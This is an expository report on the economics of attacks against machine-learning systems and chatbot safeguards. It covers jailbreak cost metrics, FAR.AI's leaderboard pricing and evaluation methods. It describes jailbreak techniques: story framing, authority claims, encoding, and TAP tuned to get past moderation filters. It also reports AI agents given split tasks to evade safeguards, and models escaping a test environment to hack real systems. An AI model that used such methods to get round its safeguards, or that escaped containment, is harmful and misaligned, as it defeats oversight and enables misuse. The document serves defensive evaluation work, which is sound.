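The best-known field evidence on machine learning comes from an older paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which presents three cases from companies and a contest.

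The first case is Facebook's system for stopping spam, which has four layers. The first three check whether a program is behind an action, whether the account is genuine, and whether the account behaves like a spammer's. Only the fourth examines the content, and the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are most useful there. The first layer blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need, and blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer stopped them. This case describes the defenses and not the spam that gets past them, but it shows why an attack that beats a classifier in a laboratory may fail against the whole system.

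The second case does cover evasion. A security company used image classifiers to recognize phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse it. These were the most common tricks:

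| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |

Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and none of them requires gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may still have used gradients, because they can't tell from a finished page how someone made it. They also chose the pages from cases the detector was uncertain about, which excludes any page that fooled it into a confident "safe" score. The sample is therefore good evidence about attacks that partly worked but weaker evidence about the most successful ones.

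In the third case, a 2021 contest, participants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages, without changing their appearance, until seven detectors rated them harmless. The detectors returned a score for each attempt. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, needed 320 queries because they knew web code extremely well, but they finished on the last of the 42 days. A person working alone needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, probably with an automated program and little human effort.

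The winners' attack used the fewest queries, but it took more expertise and probably more time than the others. They worked for less than the full 42 days, because they deliberately waited to see how their rivals did.

### How much access attackers get

Many attacks in research papers would be impossible to carry out because the attacker wouldn't have the necessary access to the model. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems. Only 4.1% reported a system that gave outsiders both its parameters and a way to submit inputs, which a white-box attack needs. Another 34.6% had systems open to black-box attacks.

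| Queries an outsider can make | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | about 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% |

The remaining respondents didn't answer. Eight of the 11 published black-box attacks that the survey used for comparison needed 100 to 1,000 queries, which is too many for most of these systems. But about a quarter of respondents allowed more than 1,000, which would leave their systems open to all but one of the 11. Grosse and colleagues conclude that academic threat models often overstate what attackers can do, but that all six types of attack they studied apply to some real systems.

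The survey measured the opportunity to attack these systems, so it can't show how many people do. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, and the survey wasn't aimed at people who only use chatbots. A public chatbot is at the open end of the table because anyone can send it messages.

### How break-ins begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is the broadest recent source on computer crime in general. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, nearly all from 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of them, by phishing in 16%, by using stolen or guessed passwords in 13%, and by inventing a story to win someone's trust in 6%.

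Exploiting a flaw takes little effort once someone has published a tool for it, and many known flaws go unrepaired. In 2025, organizations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were already exploiting, down from 38% the year before. The median repair took 43 days.

Verizon collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. They can report only breaches that somebody noticed, so undetected spying isn't in the data. The percentages also don't reflect losses, so a breach that exposes a mailing list counts as much as one that closes a hospital.

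### The case for starting with cheap attacks

If most attackers use simple methods, stopping those methods should prevent the most attacks for the money. Often the remedy is already known. A new password would have kept out one hacker in the logs, who tried blank, default and weak passwords on file-sharing programs, found 814 copies of one program that accepted them, and at the peak had 582 machines mining cryptocurrency.

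Defenses against sophisticated attacks cost more and may prevent little. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this argument about systems that detect network intruders. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients or freely query it, and the paper cites earlier research that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade one. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why anyone would prioritize adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get through.

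Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the trade-off into an equation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of its inputs that are attacks, and $k$ the cost of a mistake on an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. Hardening the model pays only if it lowers accuracy by less than

$$z = \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

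Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. If all mistakes are equally bad, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. This threshold favors hardening, because it assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the hardened one handles attacks as well as normal inputs. It also ignores the extra computation needed for training. Raff and colleagues note that training a hardened model can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, and they recommend that most companies not do it.

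But the answer depends heavily on $k$. If a mistake on an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the same equation allows the hardened model's accuracy to fall to 86.3%, and if it does a hundred times as much, to 47.3%. Raff and colleagues accept that the ratio can be this large. A bank that wrongly approves an ordinary loan may recover the money, but a fraudulent borrower will have moved the money out of reach.

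*Is 99% Enough?*, an essay on chatbot safeguards, argues that developers should make attacks inaccessible to 99% of users and stop worrying much about the rest. Its reasons are that no defense will ever be perfect and that almost nobody knows how to run an optimized attack such as GCG. Researchers would still study stronger attacks, but mainly to understand models. The essay adds the conditions that developers must detect successful attacks and respond quickly, and that nobody should use a language model where a single failure would be intolerable.

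The 99% figure is a guess about how many people understand optimization, but neither the hackers in the logs nor the red-teamers who broke CYGNET used optimization. A safeguard that stopped only GCG would not block the methods most people can use. The share of users stopped is also the wrong measure, because most users never attack anything. If one person in a thousand is an attacker and all the attackers are among the most skilled 1%, a safeguard could stop 99% of users without stopping any attackers.

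### When a few attackers do most of the damage

Counting attacks is misleading if some are much more harmful than others. If $n_i$ attackers of type $i$ each succeed with probability $s_i$ and cause harm $h_i$, the expected loss is

$$\sum_i n_i\, s_i\, h_i$$

Imagine a company that faces 1,000 amateurs a year, each with a 10% chance of causing $5,000 of damage, and one expert with a 50% chance of causing $5 million. On average, the amateurs cost it $500,000 a year and the expert $2.5 million. Halving the amateurs' success rate would save $250,000 a year, while lowering the expert's from 50% to 40% would save $500,000.

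Some evidence suggests that such attackers exist. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* describes the past year as the first in which researchers documented a state-sponsored attack carried out by AI. Cisco Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that could break into an organization and stay there without human help. Its operators successfully attacked several targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

Yet Hephaestus used simple methods to get past the AI models' safeguards. Its operators divided each intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the whole plan, and described the tasks in neutral words. A skilled attacker can use every method an amateur can, and will often prefer the easy ones. So the existence of dangerous experts doesn't justify defending against sophisticated attacks first unless the defender also has reason to think the easy ones are blocked.

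### What attackers do when the easy way closes

Attackers may look for harder methods once the easy ones are blocked. In *GPT-Red* (2026), researchers trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and each time the defender learned to resist one strategy, the attacker switched to a new one. The defender's scores on separate tests of resistance rose fairly steadily, so blocking one strategy after another had a lasting benefit.

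KataGo, a free program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat KataGo, using a frozen copy of it as the opponent. Their first attack made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Finding the attack took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, but it worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. A simple rule against early passing stopped it in all 1,000 test games.

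The researchers repeated the search against the repaired program. This time the search used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, over 100 times as much as before, and found a better attack. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture. The attack won 97% of games against a version of KataGo that looked ahead far enough to be much stronger than the best humans, although amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

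This strategy took much more effort to find than to copy. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player named Kellin Pelrine, learned it from the game records and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports a score of 14 wins in 15 games. Other players have since used the strategy against several other Go programs. It still requires some skill at Go, so it is harder to reuse than a jailbreak that someone can paste into a chat window.

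### Three attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with rings. The original attack soon stopped working almost entirely. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired program with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this defense after KataGo had practiced more, and also tested two other defenses. One put the program through nine rounds of attack and repair, and the other replaced its neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. They trained new attackers against each defense. "Search" in the table is the number of look-ahead steps the defender takes before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 steps.

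| Defense | Search | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of repair | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds of repair | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Different network | 65,536 | 78% | – |

Attackers beat every defense, though the defenses made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defense at 512 steps of search won only 4% at 4,096. Winning more often at high search required a different attacker with much more training. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which people find easy to defend against once someone explains it. A human expert could still play several of these attacks by hand.

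Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took much less computation than finding a new one. Over their nine rounds, the attacks used 18 times as much computation as the repairs. This strengthens the case for defending against cheap attacks first, because a defender who patches quickly can stop most imitators. But until the patch is in place, anyone who has read about the attack can use it. In ordinary software, a typical flaw takes 43 days to repair, and many stay open indefinitely.

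### Is AI making skilled attacks cheap?

AI tools could weaken the case for ignoring sophisticated attacks by letting more people carry them out. In one of the Cisco Talos cases, a French-speaking hacker with modest programming skills used AI to turn published research on React2Shell, a serious flaw in web software, into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. The target list had 9,180 computers, and the stolen files came from 54 of them. Somebody else had discovered the flaw, but building a working system to exploit it used to take a better programmer.

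AI can also find new flaws. Cisco Talos cites an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which models escaped from a test environment, combined several real flaws and broke into working systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards. Some skilled hackers in the logs were already using AI to find many unknown flaws.

So far, though, experts seem to gain more than beginners. Beginners in the logs could get AI to write attack tools but struggled to fix or improve them. One less experienced hacker had a model test about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. Verizon found that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted malware activity involved uncommon techniques, and that the typical technique already had 55 known examples. But its data end in November 2025, before the strongest current models came out. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon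 2026 DBIR*, the researchers blame the rise in exploited flaws more on slow repairs than on AI, but expect new models to make it worse.

Fixing software flaws may become a bigger problem than the attacks themselves. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026) describes organizations receiving reports of flaws faster than they can process them, and some bug bounty programs have closed because of the backlog. If AI finds flaws faster than people fix them, more attacks will already be cheap by the time defenders address them, and last year's list of common attacks will be a poor guide to this year's.

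### What each side needs to be true

Defending against cheap attacks first is right if the field records include the most damaging attacks, if no single failure is catastrophic, and if attackers who fail at the easy methods mostly give up or choose another victim. The first condition is hard to check because the records overrepresent careless attackers and attacks that somebody noticed. The other two are reasonable assumptions for a small business worried about ransomware, but much less so for a bank's central payment system or a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

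Defending against sophisticated attacks first makes sense only if some attackers can carry them out and can't achieve the same goal more easily. The defense must also work against those attacks, and the Go defenses didn't. By the weakest-link argument, a developer gains almost nothing by blocking a gradient search while an attacker can still succeed by simply claiming to have permission. For any one target, this is a strong reason to block the easy attacks first, however dangerous the attacker.

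A company can still reasonably protect its most dangerous system against experts before it has dealt with every cheap attack on its less important ones. Strong defenses also take time to build, so work on them has to begin before skilled attackers take an interest, as Anderson's warning to the banks implied.

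## How can the cost of an attack be measured?

To block the cheapest attacks first, a defender has to compare what attacks cost, and safe makers have done this for decades. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, has its staff attack sample safes and times them. A safe rated TL-15 has to withstand 15 minutes of work with common hand and power tools. TL-30 means 30 minutes with a slightly longer list of tools, and TRTL-30 means 30 minutes against cutting torches as well. Because a rated safe can still be opened, owners use the rating to judge how soon a guard has to arrive.

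Minutes are a good measure here because the testers hold everything else constant, including the tools. People who attack computer systems differ much more in their skills, access and equipment, so time alone is a less informative measure of their attacks.

### Adding up points

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying computer products. Evaluators who follow its manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), score an attack on five factors and add up the points to get its "attack potential". The table gives the two ends of each factor's scale. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from an industry body for secure devices, compares these scales with the version for smartcards.

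| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 for under a week | 19 for over six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layperson | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for the most closely held secrets |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for very difficult access |
| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment | 9 for several kinds of custom-built equipment |

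An attack with a total below 10 counts as Basic. Enhanced-Basic starts at 10 points, Moderate at 14, High at 20 and Beyond High at 25.

Pasting an old jailbreak into DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores at most 1 point, because it took FAR.AI's researchers 15 minutes and needs no expertise, secrets, special access or equipment. If experts in several fields spend seven months extracting a key from a device, the attack scores 19 points for time and 8 for expertise. That makes it Beyond High even if they use only public documents and ordinary equipment.

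The manufacturer chooses how strong an attacker the product should resist, and the product fails if the evaluator finds any weakness that such an attacker could exploit. Weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit are called "residual". The evaluator reports them, but they don't affect the result. In *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, FMV, the defense agency that runs Sweden's certification scheme, asks evaluators to report only the residual weaknesses that an attacker in the next category up could exploit. The cheapest attack the evaluator finds therefore decides the result, as it should under the weakest-link argument.

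The scale is too coarse for most attacks on AI models. A team of experts in several fields that breaks a public chatbot within a week, using ordinary computers, scores 1 point for time and 8 for expertise. Their total of 9 still puts the attack in the Basic category, along with pasting in an old jailbreak. The points mostly distinguish attacks that take weeks from attacks that take months, and few published jailbreaks take that long.

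The smartcard version is better in that it gives more points for the time needed to repeat an attack (up to 10) than for the time needed to discover it (up to 6), so a card gets more credit if every theft is slow than if only the first one is. GlobalPlatform notes that connected devices need a different approach. Attackers can reach them remotely, so an attack that scales would be catastrophic, but manufacturers can often patch them, which is rarely possible with smartcards.

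### Cost per success

Money allows finer comparisons than points. The simplest measure divides the average amount spent on an attempt, $\bar b$, by the attack success rate:

$$\hat c = \frac{\bar b}{\text{ASR}}$$

An attack that costs $0.02 per try and works 4% of the time costs an average of $0.50 per success. One that costs $30 per try and works 90% of the time costs about $33 per success. The first is about 67 times cheaper per success, although the second would look far more dangerous to someone who compared only success rates.

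*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to test a defense that makes a small language model check the conversation for signs of manipulation before each reply. The study counted effort in whatever unit suited the attack, such as turns or fresh attempts, and compared the effort per success with and without the defense. The defense multiplied this by 3.1 for one attack, 5.2 for Crescendo and 122 for ICON.

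The cost per success of 122 is unreliable because ICON succeeded on only two of the 120 test requests. One more or one fewer success could change it by a third or more. Against an earlier training stage of the same defense, ICON succeeded on three requests, and the cost per success was 83.

### Targets that never fall

The formula also assumes that an attack will eventually work on any request if it is repeated enough times. Suppose an attack costs $0.02 per try, always works on 4% of requests and never works on the rest. The average cost is still $0.50 per success, which is correct for an attacker who will accept an answer to any of the requests. But an attacker who wants the answer to one particular question will either get it for $0.02 or not at all.

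In such cases the result also depends on when the evaluator gives up. If half of all requests succeed on the first try and the other half never do, an evaluator who stops after ten tries makes 5.5 tries per request on average, or 11 per success. One who stops after 100 makes 50.5 per request, or 101 per success, so the same defense looks about nine times as strong. If tries are independent and each succeeds with the same probability $p$, the average is $1/p$ tries per success wherever the evaluator stops.

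Miah and colleagues report results for different numbers of tries, so we can check how closely real attacks match independent tries. They used AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that develops its own jailbreak strategies. The last column shows the success rate expected after ten tries if the tries were independent, calculated from the rate after three.

| Model | After 3 tries | After 10 tries | Predicted for 10 |
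|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 90.8% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with TRACE | 11.7% | 38.3% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.3% | 95.8% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B with TRACE | 5.8% | 16.7% | 18% |

The prediction is close for the two defended models, so cost per success is a reasonable summary over this range. The prediction is less accurate for the undefended Llama model, where all ten tries failed for 9% of requests, compared with about 2% expected if tries were independent. Ten tries are too few to show how many of those requests would still fail after a thousand.

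An average can also make a useless attacker look efficient. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, had AI models attempt 39 hacking challenges and recorded what each model spent:

| Model | Spending limit per attempt | Challenges solved | Cost per solved challenge | Commands and other tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 20.6 |
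| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $1.03 | 95.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $1.45 | 144.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | $0.42 | 1.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest per solved challenge because it refused in 106 of its 117 attempts, and those attempts cost almost nothing. An attacker who chose it for its price would fail most of the challenges.

The two DeepSeek rows show how an average can obscure rising costs. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 added $18.45 to the total cost and led to four more solved challenges, at about $4.60 each. That is more than four times the average cost of those solved under the lower limit. The higher figure is the relevant one for a defender protecting a single hard target.

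### How FAR.AI prices a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to measure the cost of breaking commercial chatbots. FAR.AI's researchers took most of their 67 attack techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of the 67, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example inside a story. Another 21 add something to the message, such as a claim of authority, and 17 change its form, for example by encoding it. The remaining six are fixed follow-up messages.

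A computer spread the 1,000 random combinations evenly over the 23 main techniques. One experienced red-teamer put together the other 500 with the same even spread, but chose only additions that usually work.

The researchers had 360 harmful requests in five subject areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical details that have little legitimate use, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose. Trying every combination with every request on four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so they eliminated weak combinations early.

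| Stage | Requests in each area | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

Each combination had to pass separately for each model and area, and one that passed all three stages counted as a universal jailbreak. The first stage took only 240,000 attempts and should have rejected few good combinations, because one that works on 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of failing it.

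The automated scoring probably missed more universal jailbreaks. An answer counted only if three language-model checks found it compliant, relevant and detailed enough. A human review of 600 answers found that these checks wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% criterion. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than reported, and the cost of finding one lower.

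### What it costs to find one

FAR.AI calculated its headline prices by dividing what it spent on random combinations by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This cost per success was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. The researchers therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and runs a full test of 103 only if it looks promising. A test of 103 is large enough to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 85% fairly reliably. In simplified notation, the estimate is

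$$\text{cost} = \bar c \times \big[8 + 95\,\bar s\,\big] \times \frac{N}{W} \times r$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of an attempt, and $\bar s$ is the share of combinations that pass the short test. $N$ is the number of combinations, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests. The factor $r$ corrects for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated tricks.

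For example, suppose an attempt costs $0.02 and a tenth of combinations pass the short test. Each combination then takes 17.5 attempts on average. If one in 50 combinations passes both tests, the attacker makes 875 attempts, which cost $17.50. If the successful combinations are so similar that $r$ is 4, the price rises to $70.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
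|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Both methods give the same ranking of models, as the researchers point out, but different rankings of subject areas. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cyber was Grok's weakest area by the first method, at $24 per universal jailbreak. By the second estimate, it is the most expensive of the four areas where Grok could be broken. This is probably because many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same trick, which the first method counts separately.

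How sensibly the attacker spends affects the cost of an attack almost as much as the choice of model. Skipping the short test raises the median price across the five areas from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini and from $164 to $925 for Grok, so breaking Grok without the test typically costs more than breaking Gemini with it.

### How far to trust the prices

The researchers report a cost of "over $14,200" in every case where they found nothing, including Grok in biology. They are 95% confident that an attacker searching the same way would have to spend at least that much, if there is anything to find. Because the figure depends on how much they searched, it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, or how far the cost of attacking either exceeds $14,200.

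The test leaves out adaptive methods, which an attacker could also use, because running them against so many requests would have cost too much. The researchers acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The prices for Grok and Gemini are therefore good evidence that those models are cheap to break, but the figure for the other two is the price of only one kind of attack.

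The prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude the cost of anyone's working time. Both limits matter because skill can replace a lot of spending. The red-teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often as the random ones for Grok, and about 26 times as often for Gemini. The 0.93 correlation between the random and expert results is based on only ten pairs, one for each of five areas in the two models that the attacks broke, so it isn't evidence about the two models that resisted them.

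FAR.AI also turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model's safeguards must stop any known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help in the five areas. Like the Basic level in Common Criteria, it is meant as a minimum. The researchers say passing it doesn't make a model secure, but failing it shows that the developer hasn't used defenses its competitors have already described and deployed.

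The argument for holding all models to the same minimum standard of protection is that attackers can choose which model to attack. If several models could help with the same weapon, an attacker only has to break the easiest one, and a stronger safeguard on Claude doesn't make Grok harder to break. This argument is weaker when the best-protected model is also much more capable than the others, because an easy jailbreak is of little use if the model can't do the job.

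### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives times of 10 minutes for one leading system and over seven hours for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

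This is roughly a 40-fold increase, but the two measurements cover different kinds of work. The experts broke the earlier system with a weakness that was already public, but had to invent a new jailbreak for the later one. Much of the increase may therefore come from blocking known attacks. Blocking them helps a lot against people who copy published methods, but if somebody published the new jailbreak, the later system might also take only minutes to break until the developer fixed it.

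The comparison also covers only two systems, and the institute found much less progress for some other developers, for subjects outside biology and for models with downloadable weights. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break, which suggests that safeguards improve because developers work on them, not as a side effect of better models.

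Counting hours can mislead if only the people who succeeded are included. The one high-risk break of Anthropic's newest classifiers took 30 hours to find, but participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking them in total. The time per success is the total, because an attacker doesn't know in advance whose idea will work. The 30-hour figure is still useful to a defender as the shortest time in which anyone succeeded.

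### Choosing a unit

Which of two attacks takes more resources can depend on the unit of measurement. GCG can need thousands of times as many queries as a human red-teamer, but the two take about the same number of minutes. In the hacking challenges, DeepSeek v4 Flash with the lower spending limit was slightly cheaper per success than GPT-5.5 but made over four times as many tool calls per attempt, which would give a defender watching for unusual activity more chances to notice the attack.

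Cryptographers have studied this problem in more detail. They give the cost of breaking a cipher in bits, and each extra bit doubles it. Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, compare ML-KEM-768, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, with the older cipher AES-192. In their calculation, breaking ML-KEM-768 on an ordinary computer takes $2^{186}$ steps and about $2^{132}$ units of memory. Breaking AES-192 takes $2^{192}$ steps and hardly any memory. If a bit of memory costs $m$ times as much as a bit of time, the two costs in bits are

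$$186 + 132m \quad\text{and}\quad 192$$

ML-KEM-768 is cheaper to break if memory is free, but more expensive if $m$ is above about 0.045. Official bodies disagree about whether to count memory, so they can disagree about which standard is stronger without either being wrong. Gupta and Rana prove that when the order depends on prices in this way, no single rating can rank the two standards correctly for every attacker.

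The same thing can happen with jailbreaks. Suppose an automated attack costs $10 in queries and takes ten minutes of the attacker's time, while doing it by hand costs $0.30 and takes half an hour. If the attacker's time is worth $w$ dollars an hour, the costs are

$$10 + \frac{w}{6} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.30 + \frac{w}{2}$$

Typing the messages by hand costs the same as running the program if the attacker's time is worth about $29 an hour. Typing is cheaper for someone whose time is worth less, such as a teenager with a free afternoon, and the program is cheaper for a well-paid professional.

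Each unit suits some decisions better than others:

| Unit | Most useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Setting limits and alarms on a service | Planning and computing away from the service |
| Tokens | Comparing automated attacks on one model | Differences in price between models |
| Dollars | Comparing attacks that use different resources | Skill and tools the attacker already has |
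| Expert hours | Tracking how hard new attacks are to invent | How few people have the expertise |
| Attack-potential points | Deciding which kind of attacker could do it | Large differences within one category |

Work that an attacker does without querying the model can change how effective a defense appears. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* tests a defense that alters a model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. The altered answers often contain repeated passages, and deleting these significantly raised the copy's accuracy without any extra queries.

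### After someone publishes the attack

All of these units measure a particular attacker at a particular time, and publication can make the figure obsolete overnight. If an attack costs $D$ to discover and $r$ to repeat, and $N$ people use it, the average cost is

$$\frac{D}{N} + r$$

If a thousand people use a jailbreak that costs $14,200 to find and $1 to use, the average cost is $15.20 per person. This average is misleading because the discoverer pays nearly all of the total and everyone else pays $1.

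Repeating a published attack used to take some programming, but AI now does much of that work. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents read a paper about a jailbreak, then write and check the program. The agents reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each. Eight of these had no official code available, so the agents worked from the text alone. The programs' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, some higher and some lower. The researchers chose papers that used one of two standard sets of harmful requests, so other attacks may be harder to reproduce.

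Developers can make a public attack harder again by patching against it. FAR.AI's researchers expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because providers block widely circulated ones, so they wrote their own versions of the same techniques. Other attackers can do the same. If a patch blocks only the published wording, they have to rewrite the prompt but don't have to rediscover the technique.

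## How should an evaluation cover both cheap and costly attacks?

A developer who knows roughly what attacks cost can test a defense against attacks across a range of costs, instead of reporting how often one attack succeeded. The cheap attacks should come first because they take little time to run, and a defense that fails against them needs repair before anyone runs the expensive ones.

### What to test, and in what order

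The evaluator starts by writing down a threat model that includes at least two attackers with different budgets. For a chatbot, these might be an amateur with $10 and an evening, and a professional with $1,000 and a month. The threat model should also state what each attacker knows. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška et al., 2026) distinguishes between attackers who are unaware of a defense, those who know its type, and those who know its exact rules. An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the results can pick whichever attacker makes the defense look good.

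The evaluation should next list attack families, including ones the defense wasn't built for. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside a defense's stated limits is useful research but doesn't count as breaking the defense. That is fair to the designers, but a customer still needs to know about the attack, so the list can include both kinds and mark which ones the designers claimed to stop. The families also need to differ in substance, since running two nearly identical gradient attacks adds little.

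An evaluation should start with trivial tests. For images, these are unaltered pictures, random rotations and shifts, common corruptions such as fog, and random noise of increasing strength. For chatbots, the evaluator sends each harmful request unchanged, rewords it, and resends it several times. These tests take almost no effort and give a baseline that later attacks should beat. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave at least some harmful content in response to 46% of direct requests. An evaluator who skipped that test could credit a sophisticated attack with harmful responses that the model would have given anyway.

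Next, the evaluator runs published automated attacks against the whole system with its filters switched on, and then adapts the attacks to the defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes how researchers did this for thirteen image defenses. They read each paper for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable, then studied the defense's code for more ideas.

Adapting an attack can take very little work. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested TAP, an attack in which a language model rewrites a prompt until a judge scores the answer as a full success. TAP succeeded 97.6% of the time without a filter and 28.4% of the time with OpenAI's moderation filter. When the researchers changed the stopping rule so that TAP kept going until the answer also got past the filter, its success rate rose to 88.3%, while the average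 number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. This was one attack on one small model, but it shows that testing a filter only against a fixed attack can badly overstate the filter's value.

Skilled red-teamers come last because their time costs the most and they can use the results of automated tests to decide where to begin. They are still necessary, since red-teamers broke several defenses that had stopped nearly every attack program.

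Throughout, the evaluator keeps at least one attack family hidden from the defense's developers. Any list of attacks is incomplete, and a held-out family gives some idea of how the defense will do against unlisted attacks. It should differ clearly from the families used in development. It can be used only once, because if the developers see the results and fix the problem, the next test needs a new held-out family.

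### Success against budget

For each family, the evaluator should report the success rate at every budget up to the largest one tested. Let $S_f(b)$ be the share of test cases in which an attacker using family $f$ succeeds after spending $b$ or less. One long run can provide the whole curve $S_f$ if the evaluator records how much the attacker had spent on each case when the attack first succeeded. If the run stops at $1,000, the curve ends there, and cases where the attack has not succeeded count as "over $1,000".

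Suppose two defenses have these success rates:

| | Attacks costing up to $10 | Attacks costing up to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 60% | 62% |
| Defense B | 2% | 90% |

Someone who tested only at $1,000 would choose A. But suppose 95% of attackers have $10 and 5% have $1,000. The expected success rates are then

$$A:\; 0.95 \times 60\% + 0.05 \times 62\% = 60.1\%$$

$$B:\; 0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 90\% = 6.4\%$$

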